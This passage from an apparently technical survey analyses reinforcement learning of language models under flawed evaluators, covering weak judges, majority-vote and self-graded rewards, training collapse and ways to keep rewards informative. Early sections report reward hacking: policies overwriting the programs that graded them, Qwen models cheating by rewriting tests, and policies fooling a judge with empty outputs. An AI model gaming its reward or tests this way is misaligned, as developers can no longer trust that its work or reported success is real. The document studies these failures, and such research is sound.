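These figures are shares of new credits, so they can rise even if the judge's error rates don't. If a judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria in every period, and the policy really meets 60 new ones early in training but only 20 later, the share of new credits that are wrong rises from 40% to 67%. The rise under the weak judge may be partly because the policy had largely stopped making real progress.

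However, the policy trained with the weak judge did get worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Each result comes from a single run.

The types of mistake hardly changed during training and were much the same for both judges. Often the judge gave credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, or when it touched on the right topic without making the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge.

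A better judge also can't make up for poor criteria. When the panel compared medical answers without the criteria, for 78.4% of prompts it preferred the untrained model's answer to that of the model trained by the strong judge. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for containing something, and the policy had learned to write long answers with more claims, including more false ones.

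### Whether weakness traps a policy or protects it

A weak policy earns few rewards legitimately, so training pushes it more strongly toward false rewards. But it may be unable to produce the output that earns them. Experiments support both effects.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and Tang in which policies could overwrite the program that graded them. The policies' early attempts failed and they stopped trying for a while, but later attempts succeeded, most readily where the policies rarely earned rewards honestly. A small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. This fits the calculation above, in which a trick that works half the time increases reward only for a policy that is usually wrong.

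Gupta and Joshi also describe work by Huang and colleagues, who trained a policy against a judge they had fine-tuned to grade answers. The judge's rewards diverged from the true rewards only at around step 450. Gupta and Joshi cite this as part of the evidence that a policy too weak to produce outputs the judge overrates cannot exploit the judge.

When trained with the checker that accepted near misses, Egashira and colleagues' instruction-tuned model collapsed at every tolerance except the very smallest, whereas the two models without instruction training reached a plateau. The researchers suggest that the instruction-tuned model could already write nearly correct answers, so rewarding these did not push it to improve. The flaw involving "python" did not affect this model because it never wrote that word.

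Weakness may only temporarily keep a policy from exploiting a flawed evaluator. A policy that improves under such an evaluator may later become able to exploit it, and would then plateau or decline, which is not a trap.

Within one family of models, the policy's size had little effect. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the policy. At all three sizes, the share of wrong credits under the weak judge started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These figures should have differed if larger policies were better at resisting or exploiting the judge's errors.

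Differences between model families are larger but hard to interpret. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated fewer reversed rewards than Qwen2.5-7B. This doesn't show that weaker models tolerate less noise, because the two models are about the same size and Qwen2.5-7B's very low starting score didn't predict how robust it would be.

Llama-3.1-8B may also be unstable for reasons unrelated to the evaluator. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained it on programming tasks with clean tests, its score peaked at 0.658 and then fell to 0.505. The task and training method differed from those of Lv and colleagues, but the result shows that this model's score can decline late in training without wrong rewards.

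Some of the difference could also come from earlier exposure to the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If other Qwen models were previously trained on the same problems, noisy training might only need to bring out memorized answers.

Qwen models cope better than Llama with reversed rewards, but they can be more prone to cheating. Khalifa and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi also summarise, fine-tuned six models on examples of which 1.2% contained cheating, then trained them in an environment where they could overwrite the tests. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B cheated little or not at all.

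Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used a policy with more than 32 billion parameters. Much of what researchers know about how policies respond to a flawed evaluator may therefore be specific to small and medium-sized Qwen models, and it is weak evidence about the much larger models that leading companies train.

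## Models that supply their own reward

A model can reward itself, either by counting how often its own answers agree or by grading each answer. Neither method needs reference answers, which become expensive or impossible to get as tasks get harder. But the policy is then also the evaluator, so each training step changes the evaluator's error rates along with the policy.

### A vote between two answers

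Suppose a policy answers a question with two possible answers three times, giving the correct one with probability p each time. Each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0.

A correct answer is in the majority unless both of the others are wrong. A wrong answer is in the majority unless both of the others are correct. So

TPR = 1 − (1 − p)²

FPR = 1 − p²

J = p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

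J is negative when the policy is right less than half the time and rises through zero as the policy improves, which is the pattern that can keep a weak policy from improving.

An update has more effect when the policy produces both answers often, which adds the factor p(1 − p). Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, shows that the average change in the log-odds of the correct answer, per unit of learning rate, is

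F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

| Policy is right | TPR | FPR | J | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 99% | −0.8 | −0.072 |
| 30% | 51% | 91% | −0.4 | −0.084 |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 0.4 | 0.084 |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 0.8 | 0.072 |

On average, a policy that starts out right 51% of the time moves towards always being right, and one that starts at 49% moves towards always being wrong. The formula applies to the most basic policy-gradient method. With three samples, GRPO multiplies F by √2, which changes the speed but not the threshold.

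Taking more votes doesn't help a policy below the threshold. For a policy that is right 40% of the time, J falls from −0.2 with three votes to about −0.42 with nine, because a larger vote more reliably picks the policy's most common answer, which is wrong in this case.

### Why scattered mistakes help

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote with less than half the votes, as long as it gets more than any single wrong answer. Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over 40 wrong answers, at 2% each. In a vote of 64 answers, the correct one will almost always win. Another policy might be more accurate, at 30%, but give one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The vote will then usually pick that wrong answer.

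In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train a model on a benchmark's questions without the reference answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to each question, the most common one serves as the label, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

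Early in training on AIME, the majority answer, which served as the label, was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Every reward is correct when the label is right, and even a wrong label correctly gives zero to any wrong answer that doesn't match it. Few wrong answers did match, because the model's mistakes were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of all its answers. The incorrect rewards all fell on the 63% of problems with wrong labels, where about one reward in eight was incorrect.

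The 92% figure overstates the quality of the signal. The model was right only about 13% of the time, so a checker that rejected everything would have given correct rewards about 87% of the time. When a problem has a wrong label, J is negative even if most rewards are correct, as it is with a wrong reference answer that the policy often gives. GRPO also magnifies the few wrong acceptances.

Zuo and colleagues note that the weaker the model, the more accurate these rewards can be. This is partly because a model that is usually wrong produces more answers that the vote can correctly reject. However, the weakest models did not gain the most on AIME. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

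The results on multiple-choice questions fit the idea that the scattering of wrong answers matters. GPQA has four options per question, so wrong answers can spread over only three. On GPQA, the scores of the six models in the main comparison changed by −1.4 to +4.9 points, while on MATH-500 they rose by 7 to 40 points. The models may also simply have known less about science than about mathematics.

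Some of the gain on MATH-500 probably came from learning to finish answers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%, while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have been cut off before finishing. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose by only 16.8 points.

### Past the first majority

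*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes training on majority votes as *sharpening*, which means strengthening the model's existing preferences. In the paper's analysis, a complete update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If β is 1 and the majority answer starts at 40%, three such updates raise its probability to 64%, 83% and then 93%. Real training takes smaller steps, but the paper proves that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and each step makes it more likely, the policy ends up giving only that answer.

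Training can raise accuracy above the untrained model's majority vote, which would be the limit if each problem behaved this way. In one test, the most common of 1,024 answers from untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right for 50.8% of problems, but after training, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time on average. He et al. give the benchmark as AIME 2024, although the trained scores match those that Zuo et al. report for AMC, an easier competition. On either benchmark, some majorities must have changed from wrong to right, most likely because of what the model learned from other problems.

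Training on one problem at a time rarely has this effect. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, using the model's confidence in its answer as the reward. In 22 cases the model kept the answer it initially preferred, right or wrong, and became more confident in it. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

They then trained the model on six other problems, again one at a time, where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. These were the same two that had switched from wrong to right in the first experiment, so the model may already have been close to solving them.

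### Improvement followed by collapse

On a large set of problems, the improvement doesn't last. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, its scores on three benchmarks matched or beat those of a copy trained with the true answers. Later, its answers agreed with one another more and more while their accuracy fell. Changing the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty or the number of votes sometimes delayed the decline but rarely prevented it. Even with the most stable combination of settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

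The collapse came sooner with more votes. It happened within 180 steps with 32 answers per problem and within 220 steps with 16. With eight or fewer, it did not happen during one pass through the data.

The protection that scattered mistakes provide disappears as the answers converge. When all eight answers to a problem are the same wrong one, all eight rewards are wrong. He and colleagues define a model as collapsed when less than 1% of its rewards are correct. In runs with settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers.

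A poor starting model therefore tends to collapse sooner. He and colleagues argue that the important factor is whether the answers a model is confident in are usually right. Larger models can collapse sooner than smaller ones. Qwen3-4B collapsed earlier than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model collapsed earlier than its 3-billion-parameter relative.

Over 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 problems and collapsed when trained on 512 or more. It even stayed stable on 32 problems chosen because the model's majority answer to each was wrong. After about 100 steps, every label in that run was wrong, yet the model's scores on two benchmarks had improved.

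On those 32 problems, the evaluator rewarded only wrong answers, so the threshold argument correctly predicts that the model would get worse at them, but it doesn't predict what happens on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that training on so few problems changes the model only locally, and they found that it moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. That would explain why the wrong labels did little damage on other problems, but not why the scores rose. The model may have learned to format its answers better or to commit to one approach, which would help on problems where the approach it already favored is right.

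### Why the number of problems matters

Ding offers an explanation for the effect of dataset size. In his model, there are N problems with two answers each, and half of them lean towards each answer. Part of the log-odds for each problem is private, and part is common to all of them:

log-odds for problem i = private part i + λ × shared part

The shared part stands for anything in a network that moves all answers the same way, such as a preference for a certain number. The constant λ measures how strongly the shared part affects each problem.

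The private parts and the shared part change at different speeds. With N problems, each private part gets only 1/N of the training, so each problem sharpens more slowly in a larger dataset. The shared part learns from every problem, so its speed doesn't depend on N. In a larger dataset, it has more time to grow before the individual problems settle.

Suppose chance shifts the policy slightly towards answer A on every problem. If the policy is still undecided, it now sharpens faster on problems where it leans towards A and more slowly on those where it leans towards B. The average update therefore favours A, and the shared shift grows. If it grows enough, the policy also switches to A on the problems where it leaned towards B, and so gives the same answer to every problem.

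In confident models, a push towards A dies out because F stops rising. F peaks at 0.096, when the preferred answer has a probability of 79%, and then falls because the samples almost always agree. Past that peak, a push towards A slows change on problems where the model favours A and speeds it up on problems where the model favours B, which counteracts the push.

Ding derives the critical number of problems, above which the policy collapses. With a constant fitted to simulations, it is

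critical N ≈ 2.6 / (λ² × ln(0.096/F))

where F is its value at the start of training. In simulations with λ at 0.1, the critical number was 189 when the preferred answers started at 54%, 536 when they started at 62%, and 8,740 when they started at 75%. Policies that started above 79% never collapsed, even in runs ten times as long.

The simulated policies started with the right preference on 80% of the problems. Those that collapsed fell to 50%. Those that escaped collapse stayed near 80% instead of improving, because they became more confident in their initial preference on each problem, even when it was wrong.

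Ding also tested the theory on a small Transformer that identifies which half of a six-digit sequence has the larger sum. A version designed to prevent any shared push never collapsed, and restoring the push brought the collapse back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory poorly predicted the outcomes of individual runs. It gave one network almost no risk of collapse because the network was so confident, yet that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Changes in the network during training explain some of the theory's errors, but not this one.

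Rewarding the network for a balanced mix of answers stopped it from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance. It settled on a different rule unrelated to the task. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it remains unknown whether the theory explains the change He and colleagues observed between 128 and 512 problems.

### When exploration makes the start decisive

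Hwang and Hwang studied whether *exploration* can prevent the collapse. By this they mean any term in the reward or training loss that keeps the policy spread over several answers. In their simplest version, a term of strength c pulls the policy towards giving all n possible answers equally often, and each answer earns a reward equal to the probability that another sample matches it.

If c is below 1/n, the policy commits to one answer. If c is above n/(4(n − 1)), it spreads evenly over all of them. With ten possible answers, these limits are 0.10 and 0.28. In between, the outcome depends on the starting policy. When one answer leads with probability M and the others are equally likely, the turning point is the value of M below one half that satisfies

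c = n/(n − 1) × M(1 − M)

For ten answers and a c of 0.2, M is about 24%. If the leading answer is correct, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy falls to 10%, the level of random guessing, while one that starts at 30% rises to about 76%.

This is a trap because the same reward improves the stronger policy and worsens the weaker one. The reward favours the correct answer in both cases, so J isn't negative, but the weaker policy's agreement is too slight to overcome the pull towards guessing. With majority votes, ten answers and groups of 16, the corresponding range of c is 0.36 to 0.77, at least for policies with one leading answer.

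If the most probable answer is wrong, this kind of exploration can keep the correct answer available but can't make it the most probable. It treats all answers alike, so two answers that reach equal probability stay equal. To overtake the leading answer, another answer would first have to become equally probable, and the two would then stay tied. The proof covers one problem in isolation, but in a language model, training on other problems can still change which answer leads.

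Hwang and Hwang tested a related method, a bonus for rare answers, on 128 MATH-500 problems. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and chose the problems so that its most common answer was wrong on half of them. The table gives the share of problems solved with one attempt and with 32.

| Training | Solved with one attempt | Solved within 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4% | not reported |
| Majority votes | 48.1% | 56.1% |
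| Majority votes with the bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% |

Without the bonus, single-attempt accuracy approached 50%, the share of problems on which the model's majority answer was correct at the start of training. The model had learned to give those majority answers more consistently, but little else. The bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but hardly improved single-attempt accuracy.

When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 answers, the score was 60.3% for the untrained model, 56.9% after training with the bonus, and 52.6% after training with majority votes. Both kinds of training therefore made the model worse for a developer who has a good way of choosing among answers.

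### Models that grade their own writing

Voting works only when answers can match exactly, which rules out essays and most advice. For those tasks, the model can grade its own outputs instead. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write several responses to each prompt, score them, and train on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses. Over three rounds, the model got better at following instructions and at judging responses.

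Smaller models did less well. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, repeated the procedure with versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3 with about 7 billion parameters. When they prompted the model to act as a judge, its performance fell from the first round. They then tried a reward that needs no judging prompt, based on how much more likely an answer has become since the start:

reward = log(current probability) − log(starting probability)

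They compared this with an outside evaluator that combined a separate reward model with the tasks' true answers. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks covering science questions, common sense and grade-school mathematics.

| Model and evaluator | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, itself | 49.35% | 48.00% | 40.08% |
| Llama-2, outside evaluator | 49.35% | 58.86% | 59.35% |
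| Llama-3, itself | 80.24% | 80.99% | 80.71% |
| Llama-3, outside evaluator | 80.24% | 83.09% | 82.12% |

Llama-2 improved by 10 points with the outside evaluator, so it was able to learn, and its own rewards must have held it back. Llama-3, the stronger model, stayed at roughly the same level under its own rewards. This is among the closest results to a trap in practice, but the two models differ in much more than starting quality, and they had different evaluators because each evaluated itself.

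The rewards were also unstable. After one round of training, the Llama-3 model and its predecessor ranked only 39% of answer pairs the same way, below the 50% expected from chance. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was forcing distinctions between answers of similar quality. Their method, CREAM, gives a preference less weight when successive models disagree more. After two rounds, CREAM reached 50.51% with Llama-2 and 83.37% with Llama-3.

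CREAM prevented the decline, but Llama-2 gained only about a tenth as much from it as from the outside evaluator. Checking whether successive models agree can reveal unstable preferences, but not a mistake that both models make.

*Mind the Gap* tested self-grading before any training. Models wrote 128 answers to each mathematics problem, graded them and kept the best-rated ones. The paper measured the resulting gain in accuracy, which has the same sign as J when the filter accepts or rejects each answer.

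The improvement was zero or negative for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B under nearly every grading method, even though these models solved some of the problems. It was positive in larger models when they reasoned before grading. The share of the possible improvement that was achieved rose with the computing power used in pretraining.

When one model graded another's output, filtering helped more if the grader was stronger and less if the writer was stronger. The smallest models therefore missed their own mistakes because they were weak graders, not because the mistakes were especially hard to catch.

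The result supports one requirement for a trap, that J is zero or negative while a model is weak. But it comes from comparing different models, so it doesn't show that J would rise if one of the small models improved. The larger models did not keep improving either. The benefit of filtering shrank to about zero within a few rounds of self-training, regardless of model size, which looks more like a plateau.

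### A proof that iteration overcomes a poor start

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of training rounds, which seems to contradict the idea of a trap. The reward is the log-probability that the model assigns to its own answer. In each round, the model trains on n pairs of its own answers, while a penalty keeps it close to the previous version.

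The proof measures the starting model by κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its most likely answer. If that probability is 1% on every prompt, κ is 100. The result limits how often the final model gives its most likely answer a probability of 1 − δ or less. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, that share of prompts is at most

(1 / (γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ / (1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

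T is the number of rounds, c is the lowest probability of the most likely answer across all prompts and rounds, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between that answer and the second most likely one. Only the second term in the square brackets depends on the starting model. With 10,000 pairs per round and a c of 0.01, that term shrinks by a factor of about 3.3 each round.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

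- The class of models under study contains the ideal result of an update.
- The most likely answer never has a probability below c, on any prompt or in any round.
- It always stays ahead of the runner-up by at least γ.

None of them requires the most likely answer to be correct. "Failure" in the theorem means that a model lacks confidence in its most likely answer, so a model that confidently repeats a mistake counts as a success.

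For example, on a question with two possible answers, a perfect update with a penalty strength of 1 squares the policy's odds of being right. A policy that is right 30% of the time drops to 15.5% after one update, 3.3% after two and 0.1% after three. It becomes steadily more confident, as the theorem guarantees, but ends up almost always wrong. The threshold between improving and getting worse is 50%, as with majority votes. The theorem uses a much weaker penalty, which speeds up the change but doesn't alter its direction.

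The guaranteed benefit of iteration is also smaller than it looks, even for confidence. Because c also covers the starting model, κ can't exceed 1/c. The second term in the square brackets therefore never exceeds the first, even after one round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. Real training may improve more than this result guarantees.

For long answers, the bound may not restrict anything. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. With 10,000 pairs, the bound is then above 1 for any realistic gap between the top two answers, which rules nothing out because the share of prompts it limits can never exceed 1.

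The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a weak model getting stuck and becoming more confident in its mistakes. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds make a model consistent with itself rather than with any outside preference. They cite the success of Yuan and colleagues' method as support, but that method used written judgements rather than log-probabilities. The theorem's reward is closer to the one that made Llama-2 worse in CREAM.

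### Small models on an easy checking task

A small model can improve by grading itself when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 arithmetic puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The player has to search for the right expression but can check it with a short calculation. The model wrote an expression and then judged it in response to a separate prompt, and that verdict was the reward.

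Both models improved more than with a reward for confidence. Around step 200, the share of correct rewards fell as the policy began to exploit its own grading. It then recovered and stayed above one half, while true accuracy kept rising. In the collapse under majority votes, by contrast, the rewards did not recover.

The starting model still mattered. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B rose from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two grading prompts. The base model improved only with the more detailed prompt, which told it to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression and not to look for its own solution.

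## Ways to keep the evaluator informative

An evaluator can trap a weak policy only if J rises as the policy improves, J is zero or negative while the policy is weak, the evaluator's scores determine which way the policy moves, and nothing else moves the policy past the threshold. A developer can prevent the trap by breaking any one of these conditions. Updating the evaluator can keep J positive on the policy's current outputs. Adding outside labels makes training depend less on the evaluator's scores. Demonstrations or easier problems can lift the policy over the threshold even if the evaluator stays the same.

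### Measuring J during training

All of this effort is wasted if the evaluator was already informative. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies report the evaluator's error rates on the policy's own outputs, before and after training. An average over all prompts can hide large differences between easy and hard problems. They cite a judge that rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

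Measurement is most expensive for weak policies, because they produce few correct outputs. If the outputs are independent,

variance of estimated J = TPR × (1 − TPR) / (correct outputs) + FPR × (1 − FPR) / (wrong outputs)

Suppose a policy is right 5% of the time and the evaluator has a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, so J is 0.1. If people label n random outputs, the estimate of J has a variance of about 5.2/n. An 80% chance of distinguishing this J from zero at the 5% significance level requires a standard error of about 0.036, and therefore roughly 4,100 labels. Only about 205 of those outputs would be correct, and estimating the TPR from so few accounts for 95% of the variance. If the policy were right half the time, about 780 labels would be enough.

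The number is so large because 6.0% of the outputs this evaluator accepts are correct, barely more than the 4.1% of those it rejects. Measuring four difficulty groups at three points in training could take 49,000 labels if the policy were right 5% of the time in each. Where reference answers exist, an exact checker can supply the labels at almost no cost, as in the runs that Agnihotri and Kapoor logged. A developer can therefore measure a judge's J on such tasks, but it may be different on the tasks that need a judge.

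Tracking the policy's true accuracy is an alternative to measuring J, since it shows directly whether training is working. Debiasing methods try to do this with fewer human labels. They average a large number of cheap judge verdicts, then use a small labelled sample to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much this can save. In this report's notation, with a for the share of outputs the judge accepts, the labels go at most this many times as far:

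1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = J² × q × (1 − q) / (a × (1 − a))

Their main theorem covers judges that agree with the true verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so debiasing can reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts the judge gives. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the reduction exceeded half only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

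The theorem assumes a policy that is right at least half the time, but swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" gives a version for weaker policies. If a policy is right 5% of the time, an evaluator must agree with the truth more than 95% of the time to save more than half the labels, and it would reach 95% just by rejecting every answer. For this policy, an evaluator with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 would save about a quarter of the labels, and the one with a J of 0.1 would save about 0.2%.

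Dividing the outputs into groups helps somewhat. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) group outputs by the judge's confidence and estimate the failure rate, TPR and FPR together within each group, restricting TPR and FPR to ranges that are plausible given the labelled outputs. With few labels, their method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, roughly what 40% more labels would achieve.

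If the ranges are wrong, the estimate is biased. By Shen and colleagues' formula, when a policy is right 5% of the time, a small mistake about the FPR adds 19 times as much error to the estimate as an equal mistake about the TPR, because nearly all the outputs are wrong. They tested the method on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot responses, using fixed models rather than a policy in training.

### Updating the evaluator

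If J falls because the policy has moved away from the evaluator's training data, new training data can restore it. PRIME, which Cui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, does this at every training step for a process reward model, which scores the parts of a solution as well as the whole. The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same model. The policy writes solutions, and an exact checker marks the final answers. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward model then trains on the same batch, with the checker's results as labels.

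Cui and colleagues argue that training against a fixed reward model eventually leads to overoptimization, so their method, PRIME, updates the reward model as the policy trains. Gupta and Joshi cite this work as evidence that an offline process reward model, which is not updated, becomes less accurate during training. Updating requires extra computation at every step and an exact verdict on every solution. PRIME therefore keeps a learned evaluator current but still needs a checker, whose verdicts a developer could already use to reward the policy.

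A developer can also fine-tune a judge to resist particular tricks. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Li and colleagues in which policies learned to fool a judge, mostly with empty outputs. Fine-tuning the judge on short strings that had fooled it cut the average number of false positives in a run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the updated judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

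Human labels are harder to renew. DIAL, the method in Wu and Choudhury (2025), *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, uses old labels and new, unlabelled outputs to adapt a reward model. After each round of its training, the policy generates new responses. The reward model then learns to keep ranking the old labelled pairs correctly while representing old and new responses so similarly that a second network, the critic, can't distinguish them. The aim is for whatever separates good from bad among the old responses to do the same among the new ones.

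Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound:

error on new outputs ≤ error on old outputs + (K/2) × distance between old and new outputs

where K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar outputs. They tested DIAL during training on prompts that might be harmful, where the policy had to choose correctly between answering and refusing. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on new prompts.

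Making old and new outputs look alike to the reward model can also go wrong when the share of good outputs changes, as it can when the policy changes. Suppose 20% of the old outputs were good and 80% of the new ones are. If the reward model represented the two sets identically, it would give them the same distribution of scores. A model that separated good from bad perfectly among the old outputs would then give low scores to at least 60% of the new outputs even though they were good. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the model can match the wrong things and that training against a critic can be unstable.

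Their results also show that a reward model is much less accurate without new labels when the change is large. A reward model trained on short fragments of student arguments had a correlation of 0.516 with human scores for whole essays. DIAL raised this to 0.577, but training on labelled essays gave 0.857.

An evaluator that learns from the policy can also get worse along with it, even as the two increasingly agree. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) compared two ways of training on majority votes. Training tended to collapse when the current policy supplied the votes, but it was much more stable and reached comparable performance when the votes came from the starting model and stayed fixed.

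But freezing doesn't always help. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy learned to exploit a frozen measure of the model's confidence after about 100 steps, while a version that changed with the policy kept working for all 150 steps. In longer runs elsewhere, rewards for confidence also collapsed. A frozen scorer may be easier to exploit than a frozen label because it rates anything the policy writes, which gives the policy more room to find mistakes. With a frozen label, the policy can do no worse than learn the one answer it contains. Whether an update brings in outside information probably matters more than how often it happens. PRIME's reward model is updated using an exact checker, whereas a majority vote uses only the policy's own answers.

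### Labels from outside

With outside labels or with exact verdicts at regular intervals, the policy's direction no longer depends on the evaluator alone. It still does if the updates are instead corrected for known error rates. The three methods below all start from majority votes, which mislead the policy most where a popular answer is wrong.

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has the policy write eight answers to each problem. Software translates the problem and the most common answer into Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, and looks for a proof. If it finds one, every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. If it doesn't, a fallback called ResZero slightly penalises the most common answer and favours the more popular of the others. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 mathematics problems.

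| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 32.64% | 30.92% | 41.42% |
| Proof check, otherwise majority vote | 28.26% | 30.55% | 34.16% |
| Proof check, otherwise no reward | 33.48% | 30.63% | 43.23% |
| Proof check, otherwise ResZero | 35.40% | 31.85% | 43.90% |
| True answers | 35.56% | 31.53% | 43.90% |

The full method matched training on the true answers. The first two rows should have the same scores, because the proof check has no effect if the majority answer earns a reward whether or not Lean can prove it. But their scores differ by up to 7 points, so chance or some undescribed detail of the set-up can change scores by more than the 1 to 3 points by which the full method beat majority voting.

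The proof check also makes mistakes. It accepted 88.0% of correct answers, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. An LLM judge accepted more of the correct answers (96.1%), but only 75.9% of the answers it accepted were correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the proof check's mistakes to the steps before the proof, such as the translation into Lean.

When Lean fails to prove a correct majority answer, ResZero penalises that answer, and the effect on training is larger than the small penalty suggests. Suppose five of the eight answers agree and the other three all differ. ResZero gives each of the five a reward of about −0.002 and each of the other three about +0.004. GRPO normalises these rewards to advantages of −0.77 and +1.29, as large as those from an ordinary reward. The method requires one proof attempt per problem at each step, and it works only for problems that software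 can translate into formal mathematics.

Where no program can check the answer, a developer can pay people to label some of the problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested which problems to choose. They rank problems by how much the true label would change the eight answers' advantages, measured as the distance between the two lists:

gap = √(sum of (true advantage − advantage from the vote)²)

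Suppose five of eight answers are the same wrong answer, two are correct, and one is wrong in another way. The gap is about 5.3, close to the maximum of 5.7. If none of the eight is correct, the gap is 2.8, because the true label would only cancel a misleading update, with no correct answer to reinforce. Labels are therefore most valuable for problems that the policy sometimes solves but usually gets wrong in the same way, where J is negative.

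Calculating the gap requires the true label, so their method, CARE, predicts the gap instead. One small network estimates whether the majority answer is right, using features such as the lengths of the answers and how often they agree. CARE keeps the majority answers that this network rates most likely to be right. Among the remaining problems, a second network picks those with the largest expected gap for labelling, and CARE drops the rest. Both networks learn from the labels as they come in. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three sizes of Qwen3 base model.

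| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.18% | 32.03% | 36.52% |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.86% | 32.15% | 35.46% |
| True labels for the 20% with the largest gap, votes for the rest | 22.76% | 34.95% | 39.51% |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.67% | 37.07% | 43.59% |
| True labels for all | 26.69% | 41.14% | 44.59% |

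Labelling randomly chosen problems did not help. But the comparison overstates the benefit of choosing well, because CARE also drops unreliable votes while the other methods keep them. Even a perfect choice of problems made no difference to the smallest model when the bad votes were kept. Every method of choosing problems did better when Wang and colleagues trained on the labelled 20% alone than when they included the votes. A developer with a small budget for labels should therefore first stop training on votes that are probably wrong.

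CARE needs true labels for one problem in five, but adds little computation. For the smallest model, labelling 40% of the problems worked as well as labelling all of them. As with the proof check, the tests covered wrong majority answers, mostly in mathematics, but did not include a judge with exploitable weaknesses.

An outside signal can help even if most of what it approves is wrong. In Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, a language model rewrites each solution as a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets extra votes. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the answers approved this way were correct. Training on the weighted votes still beat ordinary majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

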